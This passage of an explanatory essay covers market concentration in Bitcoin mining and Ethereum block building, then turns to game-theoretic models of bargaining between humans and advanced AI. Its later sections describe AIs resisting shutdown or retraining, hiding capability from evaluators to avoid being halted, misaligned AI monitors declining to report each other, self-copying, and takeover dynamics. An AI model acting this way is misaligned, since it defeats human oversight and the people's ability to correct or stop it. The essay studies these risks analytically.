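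| 0.5 | 1.05 | 52.4% | 4.8% | 27.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 90.1% | 1.0% | 81.2% | 0.01% |

The eleventh miner, with costs 20% below everyone else's, gets 3.5 times as large a share as each rival and about 12 times the profit. If it faced a thousand such rivals instead of ten, it would still hold just over 20%. Arnosti and Weinberg prove that, in general, if a miner takes part, any rival with costs x% lower must hold at least x% of all the computing power.

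A single low-cost miner never quite drives the others out, because its incentive to expand shrinks as its share grows, but two low-cost miners can. If two miners pay 0.5, the cost at which mining stops being worthwhile falls to 1, and everyone who pays 1 leaves. In general, a miner stays in only if the percentages by which its cheaper rivals undercut it add up to less than 100. A second highly capable competitor therefore limits the first one's share but leaves everyone else worse off.

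These results assume that miners only want the prize. But a miner with most of the computing power could block other people's payments or erase past ones, and it might value that power for its own sake. In the second row of the table, the cheap miner could raise its share to 51% if the other ten did not react. It would then lose about 6% of the prize instead of making a profit of 7%, which a miner that wanted control might accept.

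### Economies of scale

Large mining operations also pay less per unit as they grow, because they get bulk discounts and cool their machines more efficiently. Arnosti and Weinberg model this by making rewards proportional to qᵅ, where α is slightly above 1. With an α of 1.1, a miner who doubles their investment gets about 2.14 times the weight in the contest.

A miner with share x now spends αx(1 − x) to earn a reward of x, so it loses money unless x is at least 1 − 1/α. At most α/(α − 1) miners can therefore survive, even if they all face the same prices. The limit is 21 miners when α is 1.05 and 11 when α is 1.1.

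Economies of scale can also protect miners who arrived first. When α is 1.1 and eleven miners already share the prize equally, a newcomer whose costs are 8% lower gains nothing by entering, because it would have to start out large and share the prize with the other eleven. Without economies of scale, the same newcomer would enter and become the largest miner.

David Rosenthal, who blogs as dshr, made a similar argument in 2014 about all networks of this kind. Income rises in proportion to what a participant contributes while costs rise more slowly, so profit margins grow with size and a few participants come to dominate. In 2024 he reviewed the argument and found that five or fewer pools had dominated Bitcoin mining throughout the decade.

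Paying large miners less per machine would not offset their economies of scale, because they could split their machines among false names, as token holders can split their tokens under quadratic voting. Arnosti and Weinberg aim only to stop large miners from earning more than their proportional share. A large miner can earn more than that when two miners find blocks at almost the same time, because only one can count. The miner that finds the next block decides which, and a large miner is more likely to find it and choose its own.

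### Unequal skill under proof of stake

Ethereum replaced mining with proof of stake. Participants called validators lock up some of the currency as a stake, and the software picks one at random to propose each block, with probability proportional to its stake. Arnosti and Weinberg expected this to reduce concentration, because the price of a currency varies much less from place to place than the price of electricity.

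However, validators can differ in how much they earn from a block. Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden (2024), in *Centralization in Block Building and Proposer-Builder Separation*, study a contest in which everyone pays the same for stake but skilled producers earn more per block. If at least k others earn at least a fraction γ of what the best producer earns, nobody's share in equilibrium can exceed:

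1 − γk/(k + γ)

If ten other participants are at least 90% as good as the best, the leader's share is limited to about 17.5%. The result is an oligopoly rather than a single winner, as in mining, because the leader's additional stake competes with its existing stake.

The limit rises quickly as the skill gap widens. A producer that earns 40% more per block than each of ten equal rivals will hold a third of the stake, a critical security threshold for many proof-of-stake blockchains. If it earns twice as much, it can hold slightly more than half, and adding more rivals of the same quality won't bring it below half. Only competitors nearly as good as the leader reduce its share by much.

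### Reinvesting the rewards

This contest takes place once. In practice, validators can add their rewards to their stake and so improve their chances of earning more. Ioanid Roşu and Fahad Saleh showed that validators' shares of the stake still stay roughly stable over the long run if every validator earns the same reward per block and rewards are small compared with the total stake.

Suppose a validator has 10 of the 100 coins staked, and the next block pays one coin. The validator has a 10% chance of ending up with 11 of 101 coins and a 90% chance of having 10 of 101. Its average share after the block is still exactly 10%, because every validator's stake grows at the same average rate.

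If a more skilled producer always earns more per block than the others, and all of them reinvest everything, its share of the stake eventually approaches 100% from any starting point. In one example from Bahrani and colleagues, the best producer starts with 10% of the stake. Cutting its advantage over the others from 50% to 10% can make it take roughly 100,000 times as many blocks to reach 33%.

That reassurance depends on each block paying the same amount however large the total stake has become, so that later blocks change the shares less and less. If rewards grow with the total stake, everyone's holdings grow at a steady rate, and small advantages matter much sooner. Someone whose holdings grow by 7.5% per period against everyone else's 5% goes from a tenth of the total to a third in 64 periods. With a fifth of that advantage, 5.5% against 5%, it takes 317 periods, only about five times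 as long.

If two participants start out equal and grow at 6% and 5% per period, the faster one will have about 72% of the total after 100 periods and 99% after 500, even if neither breaks a rule or takes anything from the other.

The contest and the growth calculation give different answers because the leader in the contest stops expanding when more stake no longer pays for itself, while the leader in the growth calculation always reinvests everything. An investor who wants income will probably behave more like the first leader, and one who wants control more like the second.

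### Buterin's argument about growth

Vitalik Buterin applied this reasoning to companies, governments and whole societies in a late 2025 essay on the balance of power. With economies of scale, an actor with twice the resources of another can make more than twice as much progress. Its lead therefore grows a little each year until, if nothing intervenes, one actor controls everything.

Buterin names two forces that have historically prevented this concentration. One is diseconomies of scale, the internal conflicts, slow communication and costs of distance that burden large organizations. The other is diffusion, the spread of skills and ideas as workers change jobs, competitors copy products and poorer countries learn from richer ones. He worries that technology is weakening both. Automation lets a few people run a much larger organization, and a company can let millions of people use a product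 without letting them inspect or modify it. He mostly proposes policies to force more diffusion.

When the difference in growth rates is fixed, even slow imitation limits concentration. In the earlier example, one participant grows at 6% and the other at 5%. If the slower one also learns enough from the faster one to close 5% of the gap between them each period, measured on a logarithmic scale, the leader's share levels off at about 55% instead of rising towards 100%. If the slower one closes only 1% of the gap each period, the leader's share levels off at 72%.

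Economies of scale remove that safety, because the difference in growth rates increases with the lead. If an actor twice as large as its rival grows at 6% while the rival grows at 5%, and this difference rises in proportion to the logarithmic gap between them, diffusion has to close about 1.4% of that gap per period to keep the lead from widening. The two converge if diffusion is faster than that, and the leader's share rises towards 100% if it is slower. Buterin's conclusion therefore depends on whether economies of scale are stronger than diffusion, which can vary by industry.

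### Who mines Bitcoin

A small Bitcoin miner working alone might wait years for a block, so most miners join a pool, which combines their computing power and divides the rewards. Pools usually label their blocks, so anyone can count each pool's blocks. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) provides the figures for 2025. Those for 2026 come from two snapshots of Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*, each covering about a week.

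| Pool | 2025 | Around May 2026 | Early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry USA | 30% | 31.6% | 26.6% |
| AntPool | 19% | 15.3% | 21.0% |
| F2Pool | 10% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| ViaBTC | 14.5% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| These four together | 73.5% | 67.4% | 73.8% |

Miners produce only about a thousand blocks a week, so luck alone can easily move a large pool's share by a percentage point or two, though some of these changes are bigger. Individual pools' shares rose and fell, but the four together kept between two thirds and three quarters of the total. Concentration was somewhat lower in 2018, when Arnosti and Weinberg counted four pools with just over half of all blocks and six with over three quarters. In October 2026, the top six had 85%.

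Pool shares are an imperfect test of the theory because a pool's operator doesn't own most of the machines. Their owners can leave if the operator misbehaves, which limits the operator's power. Arnosti and Weinberg model the owners, whose shares are much harder to observe. They cite a 2017 study that found eleven large mining organizations together held over half of the world's Bitcoin computing power. That is less concentrated than the pools, but eleven organizations is still a small group for a system meant to have no one in charge.

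Small pools are also leaving. Binance decided to close its pool in November, and Brooks (2026) expects its miners to move to larger pools (*Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns*). The direct effect will be slight because the pool found only 0.6% of blocks in the October snapshot.

Anyone can still mine alone. EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026) reports that independent miners had found 41 blocks that year by 28 November, earning about 129 bitcoin. At one block every ten minutes, that is fewer than one in a thousand of the blocks mined in that period.

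### Maximal extractable value

Bitcoin miners differ mainly in costs. Skill matters more on Ethereum because whoever assembles a block chooses which transactions to include and in what order. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the extra money someone can make from those choices.

In a sandwich attack, a trader's purchase becomes the filling between two trades by a bot. Suppose an automated exchange holds 100 ether and 100,000 tokens, and sets its price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. Ignoring fees, a trader who pays 10 ether should receive about 9,091 tokens. Transactions wait in a public queue before they enter a block, so a bot can see the order and act on it:

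1. The bot buys first. It pays 10 ether and receives the 9,091 tokens, which pushes up the price.
2. The trader's order goes through at the higher price. It brings only 7,576 tokens for the same 10 ether, and pushes the price up further.
3. The bot sells its tokens back to the exchange for 11.8 ether.

The bot makes 1.8 ether in a few seconds, and the trader gets 17% fewer tokens. Traders can protect themselves by setting a worst acceptable price or by sending orders privately. Coin Metrics' *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum* describes a real case of this kind, in which an order waited in the public queue for ten seconds. The paper adds that some MEV is useful. For example, bots that buy a token where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive keep prices consistent across exchanges.

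Finding MEV takes fast software, capital and access to orders that others can't see, much as high-frequency trading does. Two validators with equal stakes have the same chance of proposing a block, but the block is worth more to the one that is better at finding MEV. In Bahrani and colleagues' model, this kind of unequal reward concentrates stake.

### Separating proposers from builders

Ethereum's response is proposer-builder separation. Specialist builders assemble blocks and bid to have them included, and the validator chosen to propose the next block normally takes the highest bid. The validator doesn't need to know how to extract MEV. If every validator receives the same bids, a hobbyist with a home computer earns as much from a block as a large financial firm would.

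Bahrani and colleagues tested this hope by modeling validators that can build blocks and use their own whenever it is worth more than the best bid. A validator that never builds earns the highest bid, which in equilibrium averages the value of the second-best builder's block. One that also builds can sometimes earn more. Bahrani and colleagues proved that with k equally good builders, the ratio of the building validator's average earnings to the other's is at most 1 plus a term proportional to 1/log k, so the gap shrinks as k increases.

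A term like that shrinks very slowly. If block values follow an exponential distribution and there are three builders, the reasoning in their proof allows a validator that builds its own blocks to earn up to 2.5 times as much as one that doesn't. With a hundred builders, the limit is still 1.24 times. Real gaps may be much smaller, but the theorem guarantees near-equality only when there are far more competitive builders than Ethereum has.

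It also assumes that validators are no better at building than the specialists and that extremely valuable blocks are not too common. If such blocks are common enough, a validator that rarely beats the specialists can still earn vastly more on average, because the few blocks it wins are worth so much. The second assumption might not hold on Ethereum. Pai and Resnick (2024), in *Centralization in Attester-Proposer Separation*, found that the lognormal fit builders' actual bids better than other standard distributions did, and its tail is heavier than the theorem allows.

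Another remaining advantage comes from timing. In *Mechan-stein (alt. Franken-ism)*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, mike (2024) points out that a block's value changes dramatically during the 12 seconds available to build it, so a validator that can safely wait longer before choosing a bid will earn more. mike aims to limit such advantages among validators but accepts that builders will specialize and that large ones will have an edge.

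### The builders' market

The separation moves much of the advantage of skill from validators to builders, where it has produced even greater concentration than in Bitcoin mining. In late 2022 no builder had more than a fifth of the market. By 2024, according to Pai and Resnick, three builders produced over 90% of blocks. Rated's *PBS Landscape* gives figures for about a day's blocks in June 2026:

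- Titan built 50.6%.
- BuilderNet built 29.9%.
- Quasar built 15.5%.
- Thirteen other builders shared the remaining 4%.

A single day may not be typical, but Coin Metrics also puts Titan's market share in 2026 at 47.6% and BuilderNet's at 26.0%. BuilderNet is a network of builders that share transactions, so its market share is less concentrated than it looks.

Coin Metrics describes a cycle that helps leading builders. A builder with access to more valuable transactions can bid more and win more blocks. Users who want a quick trade then have a reason to send their transactions straight to that builder, which gives it still more to bid with. A small builder cannot match this economy of scale by improving its software, because it never sees those transactions.

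To win, a builder needs to bid only slightly more than its closest rival can, and it keeps the rest of the block's value. The amount builders keep therefore roughly measures how far the best builder is ahead of the second best. Greenfield Capital, which has a stake in Titan's parent company, calculates that since the start of 2024 validators have received $1.36 billion and builders have kept about $400 million, or 29% of the validators' amount. In many recent weeks of 2026, that ratio was above 35%. Builders' true profits are lower because they pay part of this money back to the people who send them transactions. Still, one would expect such an increase if competition among builders were weakening.

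More than three quarters of this money went to validators, whom a lottery picks in proportion to stake, so the separation has done much of what its designers wanted. The builders kept the rest, and most of that share went to a few of them.

Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will write the separation into the network's rules. Validators and builders now depend on outside intermediaries called relays to pass on bids and blocks. Chowdhary (2026), in *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation*, reported that the upgrade would reach the Hoodi test network on 26 October. Developers later moved the test launch to 15 December and have not set a date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

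The upgrade removes the need to trust relays, but builders will still compete in much the same auction. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value*, simulated the new system and compared it with one in which validators build their own blocks. Under the new system, validators' income was more evenly spread, and they received 95.4% of the value of blocks. But overall profits became much less equal, because a few efficient builders won most of the auctions. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one participant earns everything, rose from 0.17 to 0.84. Real builders have kept a much larger share of the money than the simulated ones, which suggests that competition is less effective in the real market than in the simulation.

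### Selling blocks in advance

The timing of an auction can also affect concentration. Some Ethereum researchers have proposed selling the right to build a block well before anyone knows which transactions it could contain, which would reduce what validators gain from clever timing. Pai and Resnick proved that if two builders of unequal strength compete, the stronger one would win every such auction.

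In the simplest example, a block is worth between 0 and 1.25 to the stronger builder and between 0 and 1 to the weaker one, with every value in each range equally likely. If they bid after learning these values, the weaker builder wins 40% of the time, because it often has the more valuable block. If they bid in advance, they know only their average values, so the stronger builder, whose average is higher, always wins.

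The stronger builder can resell the right later if the weaker builder turns out to have a better block. But a profit-seeking owner will ask for more than the block is worth to itself, and the weaker builder will sometimes refuse a sale that would have left the owner better off. In the example, the stronger builder's share of blocks rises from 60% to 80%, and the weaker builder's average profit falls by three quarters. In a simulation with three builders, shares of 50%, 40% and 10% became about 80%, 17% and 3%.

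Both auctions give every bidder the same rights, but the later one is better for weaker builders because chance plays a bigger part in it. A rule that rewards average ability removes the occasional luck that keeps weaker competitors in business, and some may then leave permanently.

### Entry, imitation and limits to growth

In all of these models, the participants and their abilities are fixed, but real leaders face new competitors. Foundry, now the largest Bitcoin pool, mined its first blocks at the end of 2020 and overtook every other pool within about a year, as b10c recounts. An equally capable entrant can halve a leader's share, but it does not help participants with ordinary costs and may force them out.

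Imitation helps weaker competitors if they can copy what makes the leader better. They can copy a mining machine or a block-building algorithm fairly quickly, but not a contract for cheap power from a hydroelectric dam or a private supply of transactions. Competitors can sometimes share such resources instead. Beaverbuild, formerly one of the two largest builders, joined BuilderNet and now shares transactions with its other members.

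The models also assume that a low-cost miner can buy as much electricity as it likes at the same low price. In the last row of the table of eleven miners, the miner with a cost of 0.1 holds 90% of the computing power. If it could find only a ninth as much cheap electricity as it wanted, its share would fall to 11%, though it would still be very profitable. Growth runs into similar limits. Someone whose resources grow by 6% per period for 100 periods ends up with 339 times what they started with, and few markets have room for that.

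Arnosti and Weinberg also acknowledge that they treat the value of the prize as fixed, but people might trust Bitcoin less, and pay less for it, if one miner came close to controlling it. A large miner would then have a reason to stop growing, or to keep growing under several names.

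## Who upholds the rules when one side no longer needs the other

A second-price auction protects honest bidders only if the losers can't take the item anyway. Strategy-proofness means that no other bid would serve a bidder better than an honest one, but it doesn't cover theft. Every guarantee inside a mechanism has this gap, because it covers only what participants can do under the rules and assumes that nobody can profit by ignoring or replacing those rules. Vitalik Buterin has remarked that when a player goes to war against a game, the player wins. After the DAO attack, for example, most of Ethereum's users changed the blockchain to take the money back.

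Suppose a participant earns 10 by following the rules and could seize 50 by breaking them. It has reason to follow them only if it would lose more than 40 by breaking them, through punishment or the loss of people it needs. Courts, police and customers have usually made that loss large enough. An AI that could outfight the police and do without the customers might face no such loss.

### Hanson's case for shared law

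The economist Robin Hanson wrote *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) after a workshop at which about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought they had overlooked law, which he considered more important. People who have to move abroad, he argued, look for a country that wants their skills, sells good things cheaply and keeps theft and violence in check, rather than choosing one from a survey of its people's values.

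Hanson applies this to two periods. In the first, robots are not yet vastly more capable than people, and people should want them to be as able and law-abiding as possible, because such robots make the most productive partners. If robots get what they want mainly by trading for it, it matters little exactly what they want. Later, people will have few useful skills left to sell. Like retirees choosing a country, they will live on income from their property and need neighbours who respect property rights. In an enormously rich economy, even a small part of the wealth could buy a comfortable life.

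The argument depends on robots using the same law among themselves as with people. A robot that weakened people's property rights would then weaken its own. Hanson also concedes that newcomers with votes might overturn the law, and that very unhappy ones might revolt. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that he is not saying robots are harmless or that their values make no difference. He wants people and robots to live intermingled, so that many alliances include both.

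One reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, points out that people who want AI to share human values usually mean an AI that wants people to do well. Such an AI would in principle be far better than one that merely trades with people. Hanson's proposal is more persuasive as a fallback, because it could work even if nobody knows how to give an AI good values. But it works only if the strongest parties have a reason to keep upholding the law.

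### Contract and property rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026) offer such a reason in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Today an AI system is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the developer's, the developer will want to switch it off or retrain it, and a capable AI has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

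Threats of punishment add little, because the AI already expects people to shut it down. A peace treaty would not work either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would remain to hear the case. But courts can enforce small deals, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them, as corporations already can. In their example, each side gains 3 from every completed trade. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking, and can keep trading.

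This calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. If later gains are discounted steeply enough, no number of future trades makes peace the better choice, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more trades are needed. In their example, if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, all future trades together are worth only 3,000, and a side still gains more by attacking a peaceful partner. The discount has to be below 0.06% per trade for peace to be worth more. These numbers are illustrative, and a large economy could make many trades in a day, which would make the discount per trade smaller. Still, trade keeps the peace only if its future value exceeds what one side could seize.

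Even then, attacking remains the best reply to a side that is about to attack, so each side needs some assurance that the other won't. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while AIs are still weak, to show that people intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. For example, Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where the two groups have a long history of trade. But those trading partners had similar abilities, so this is weak evidence for a case in which one side could do without the other.

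Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could attack while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trade. They also worry that rights might only postpone a conflict while an AI uses its earnings to become that powerful. They would attach duties to the rights, such as disclosing how the AI uses computing power and not improving itself without human oversight, and would refuse AIs a right to copy themselves. They would also keep war harmful to AIs, perhaps with an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips, which would hurt AIs more than people.

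The duties themselves need an enforcer. Courts would punish a disobedient AI by taking its money or barring it from trade. These penalties would deter the AI only while it values money and trade and cannot overpower the courts.

### How much the weaker side can keep

A deal that avoids war can still leave the weaker side with very little. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side expects to end up with 40% by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%. If the AI instead has a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5%, the AI expects about 90% from fighting and humans about 5%. Both still prefer peace, but only on terms that leave humans with about 5% to 10%.

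Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when such a peace leaves humans better off than they were before AI. He compares the disagreement point, or no-deal outcome, with the no-interaction baseline, which is what each side would have without the other (for humans, their position before AI).

Bargaining guarantees the weaker side only its disagreement point, which may be well below its baseline when the stronger side can make it worse off for refusing. In the earlier bicycle sale, the two were the same because a buyer who walked away kept all their money.

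In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. AI makes resources in human hands s times as productive, so humans need a share of 1/s to be as well off as they were before AI, when they held all the resources. If s is 10, they need 10%.

Suppose the AI is indifferent to humans and wants only to maximize its own output. Let θ be its independence, the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human labour and institutions. Let γ be the cost humans can impose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human cooperation. If the AI leaves humans a share x and they cooperate, it produces 1 − x of that maximum. Without an agreement, it ends up with θ − γ. It therefore prefers an agreement that sustains human cooperation only if:

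x < 1 − θ + γ

| AI's independence (θ) | Cost humans can impose (γ) | Upper limit on the human share | Can humans get more than 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | Yes |
| 95% | 0% | 5% | No |
| 95% | 8% | 13% | Yes |
| 100% | 8% | 8% | No |
| 100% | 12% | 12% | Yes |

The fully independent AI in the last two rows gains nothing from human cooperation. It leaves humans 10% of its output only if it would lose more than that in a conflict. The relationship is no longer mutually beneficial, because the AI would be better off if humans did not exist.

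The AI's capability can change both quantities in the inequality, although it is not itself a term. Suppose humans can destroy 20 units of output. That is 20% of the output of an AI that can produce 100 units, but only 2% for one that can produce 1,000. In the example, this deterrent stops being enough once the fully independent AI can produce 200 units.

The inequality also shows only what the AI would accept, and the AI may be able to give humans less. Suppose it depends on humans completely, but a 5% share is enough to keep them working. If the AI has all the bargaining power, and humans would be even worse off without a deal, it will give them exactly 5%. In the example, humans then get about 62% of the payoff they had before AI.

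Once humans have too little leverage, only an AI that cares about them will keep them above their baseline. Mohseni measures this care as the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI puts on the human payoff, with the rest on its own output. Let κ be how much the AI produces per unit of resources. If the AI is fully independent and has all the bargaining power, then with s at 10 the weight must exceed:

κ / (κ + 3.68)

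The 3.68 is the rate at which humans gain from extra resources when they have a 10% share. The required weight is 0.73 when κ is 10, 0.96 when it is 100 and 0.996 when it is 1,000. These figures depend on the units for the two payoffs, but the requirement still approaches perfect alignment as κ grows.

### Promises and hidden capability

If humans can foresee losing their leverage, they may try to stop the AI from becoming more capable. Suppose humans now get 40 and the AI gets 60. A more capable AI could produce 1,000 and give humans 100, which would be better for both. But once it is that capable, it will need to give them only 10. Expecting this, humans halt development, and the two sides continue to get 40 and 60.

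A binding promise to pay the 100 would solve the problem, but it would have to bind an AI that might by then be able to outwit whatever enforces it. Mohseni recommends building commitment devices while humans can still halt development, because the terms of any later device would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

Partial alignment can make the problem worse. In one calculation, Mohseni varied how independent the later AI would be and how much bargaining power it would have. When the AI put no weight on the human payoff, humans halted development at a loss to both sides in 65% of the combinations. With a weight of 0.8, the share rose to 86%, because the AI already treated humans so well that they had more to lose. The share fell to 43% at a weight of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

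Humans also have to know when to halt an AI, and the AI may have reason to hide its capability from evaluators. Suppose humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because they cannot tell whether it is aligned and the expected harm outweighs the benefit. Let V be the value to the AI of continuing, and η the chance that evaluators detect the deception. The AI will hide its capability if doing so requires giving up less than (1 − η)V. For example, if continuing is worth 100 and evaluators detect 60% of attempts, the AI will hide its capability if that requires giving up less than 40.

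An aligned AI has the same incentive to underperform on purpose, since humans would halt it too. In this model, catching an AI doing so is therefore no evidence that it is misaligned. Mohseni recommends that humans not base the decision to halt on capability alone.

The result requires highly capable AIs to be rare enough that humans still trust a low score. It also assumes that every capable AI values continuing more than being honest with its evaluators, a preference developers might be able to change through training. Mohseni cites research showing that people can get language models to underperform deliberately on capability tests, but this doesn't show that the models would do so to avoid a halt.

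### Selection among AI variants

Aligned AI systems may not stay common, because developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, and some variants spread faster. Mohseni assumes that variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned variants leave 10% of their resources to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch 30% of the misaligned variants and take half of their resources, misaligned variants keep 85% on average, so the aligned ones, which keep 90%, spread faster. If monitors catch only 15%, misaligned variants keep 92.5% and gradually replace the aligned ones.

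Using AIs from the same population as monitors is riskier, because misaligned ones will not report each other. Suppose these monitors would catch 30% of misaligned variants when almost every AI is aligned. Misaligned variants then die out if they make up less than a third of the population, but take over if they make up more.

Aligned AIs also have reason to rely on each other to give, since a gift from one satisfies every AI that cares about humans. Those that give most grow most slowly. Mohseni proves that if any AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to the baseline share or below. A single well-aligned AI therefore cannot support humans indefinitely in this model.

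Customers who leave a misaligned AI, or a developer who retires it, sanction it just as a monitor does. If people keep choosing which systems to copy, selection could favour aligned variants. Misaligned variants are a greater danger if AIs can buy their own computing power and copy themselves without anyone's permission.

### Premises the model does not prove

Mohseni proves what follows if human leverage disappears, but he assumes that it will. His conclusions depend on several premises about increasingly capable AI:

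- It becomes less dependent on humans.
- The cost humans can impose becomes smaller relative to its output.
- It gains bargaining power, and conflict becomes more costly for humans.
- Its goals are insatiable, so that extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to what humans would gain from them.
- Variants that keep more resources spread faster.

In the model, the first two premises are enough to rule out lasting protection through trade or deterrence. They are plausible if AI and robots learn to do all human work, including building and running the chip supply chain. They could fail if economies keep creating new tasks that only people can do, or if people find new ways to inflict serious losses in a conflict.

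The most debatable premise behind the claim that AI needs almost perfect alignment is that the AI's goals are insatiable. A good general argument supports part of this premise, since more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. But the premise also requires the AI's use for resources to grow faster than technology reduces what humans need. If s rises in step with κ, the required weight in the example stays at 0.73, however capable the AI becomes. In Mohseni's simulations of independent AIs with strong bargaining power, where conflict was costly for humans, the median required weight was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them.

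An AI with a limited goal might need to care about humans only very slightly to leave them some resources. If it could achieve everything it wanted with 80% of the resources, it would lose nothing by leaving humans the rest.

### Comparative advantage

Some economists argue that AI will still need people even if it becomes better than humans at every task. Salib and Goldstein explain this with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, which would use $500 worth of her time. An accountant would take longer but charge only $300, so hiring one saves her $200. The economics writer Noah Smith, whose argument they adopt, expects AI to be in the lawyer's position. If chips are scarce and very valuable to an AI, it may pay people to maintain its servers instead of using chips to run robots.

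A more capable AI gives up more when it spends time on minor tasks, so it could gain more by hiring people to do them. But this depends on what is scarce, because people need energy to live and do not need AI chips. An AI short of energy would have reason to take the energy that people live on, and would rather do the work itself if it used less energy than a person would. Mohseni notes that Smith himself makes an exception for a world in which energy can be turned into more computing.

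Mohseni also replies that being useful is not enough. Comparative advantage means that people add something to the AI's output, so θ is below 100%. But in the example, what they add must be worth more than the 10% they need. Horses could still do useful work after tractors arrived, but that work was often worth less than their feed, and the United States lost most of its horses and mules.

People can also undercut each other. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, competition drives each group's payment down to what it would have without a deal. Only someone who controls a supply the AI cannot get elsewhere avoids this. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of the population controls such a supply. These people stay better off than they would be without a deal, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all, until the AI's independence exceeds 92%. For everyone else to stay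 better off, the AI must already care about them a lot when its independence is 50%.

Comparative advantage makes it likely that some trade will continue. The dispute is about whether human work will be worth more to AI than the resources people need to live well, and about which resources will be scarce.

### An AI that leaves people alone

An AI that does not need people might also have little reason to bother them. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, supports legal rights for AIs on grounds similar to Salib and Goldstein's. In the discussion below the post, Barnett argues that as people lose influence, there is less reason to harm them, even though harming them becomes easier. Hunter-gatherers almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to fight them.

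One objection is that people have destroyed the habitats of many wild animals without seeing them as rivals. Barnett answers that people, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements. AIs might also adopt norms that protect less capable agents, since each might one day fall behind newer AIs. And people might enhance their abilities enough to remain part of the AI economy.

Mohseni agrees that humans keep what they had if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything from them. But he argues that humans could lose out even without violence, because AIs could outbid them for land, energy and materials.

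That reply is stronger for some people than for others. When AIs bid up the price of land, a tenant is worse off, but an owner can sell at the higher price or refuse to sell. The threat to owners is that AIs will stop respecting their property, so the law becomes important again. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AIs will want what people have and whether they will have to pay for it.

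### AIs that police each other

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if many AIs need protection from one another, they might uphold a law that also protects people. It treats law as a commitment by a very large group to side with anyone under attack. Even a strong attacker then faces a much stronger majority, so the victim's own strength hardly matters.

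A majority of AIs could still agree to rob people, but the plot would be hard to organise. Suppose there are 100 equally powerful AIs and one tries to recruit 50 others. If each of the 50 has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that none does is only about 8%. The plotters would also risk becoming victims themselves, because once a majority has robbed one minority, it is easier to imagine robbing another. If people own only 1% of all wealth, taking it may not be worth that risk.

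The essay identifies two ways this protection could fail. First, some AIs might not need to recruit anyone, either because a single AI is stronger than all the others combined or because, say, 60 of the 100 AIs are copies with one goal and already form a majority. Second, there could be a clear dividing line between people and AIs. If every AI expects the others to side with AIs, none needs to organise a plot, and robbing people might not make any AI fear that it will be next. The essay therefore favours a wide variety of robots and human-machine combinations, and opposes separate laws for people and AIs.

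Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who debated Barnett, doubts that the law would hold. AIs that did not care about people would all gain by agreeing to take people's property, and he expects very capable AIs to be good at reaching such agreements. He also argues that human law relies on the human desire to follow the norms of people one respects. Almost everyone has this desire, so most police officers and judges are honest even when they could get away with corruption. In a society of agents without it, the enforcers themselves might break the rules.

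Another participant in the discussion replied that institutions restrain companies and states fairly well, even though both often pursue their own interests ruthlessly. But people still run those organisations, and those people need a habitable planet like everyone else.

Mohseni also considers AIs that compete to work with humans. Their bids raise the human share, but only to 1 − θ, which falls to zero as the AIs stop needing human help. This responds to the hope that competition will keep human work valuable, but not to the argument that AIs will police each other. On policing, he says that if another AI enforces the law, it matters whether that AI cares about humans. However, an AI that upholds property rights to protect itself could protect people without caring about them. Most of Mohseni's results leave out this motive because they treat the AIs as a single party. His result about AI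 monitors does suggest that policing could collapse once enough of the monitors defect.

The protection of human property would be fairly strong if there were many independent AIs, none of them dominant, and if any attack on human property also endangered the AIs' own. It would be weak if most AIs were copies of a few models, or if AIs could agree on a law that covered only themselves.

### AI that remains a tool

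All of this assumes that AIs pursue goals of their own. Mohseni cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who expects AI systems to stay subservient however intelligent they become, because people will set their goals. An AI that is only a tool would have no interests of its own to bargain or go to war over.

Mohseni replies that the other party in the bargain would then be the people who control the AI. The model still applies, but with these people's care for everyone else replacing the AI's. If a company or government can produce what it wants without workers, and defend itself without soldiers, the public has little left to withhold. Mohseni compares this to how states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them.

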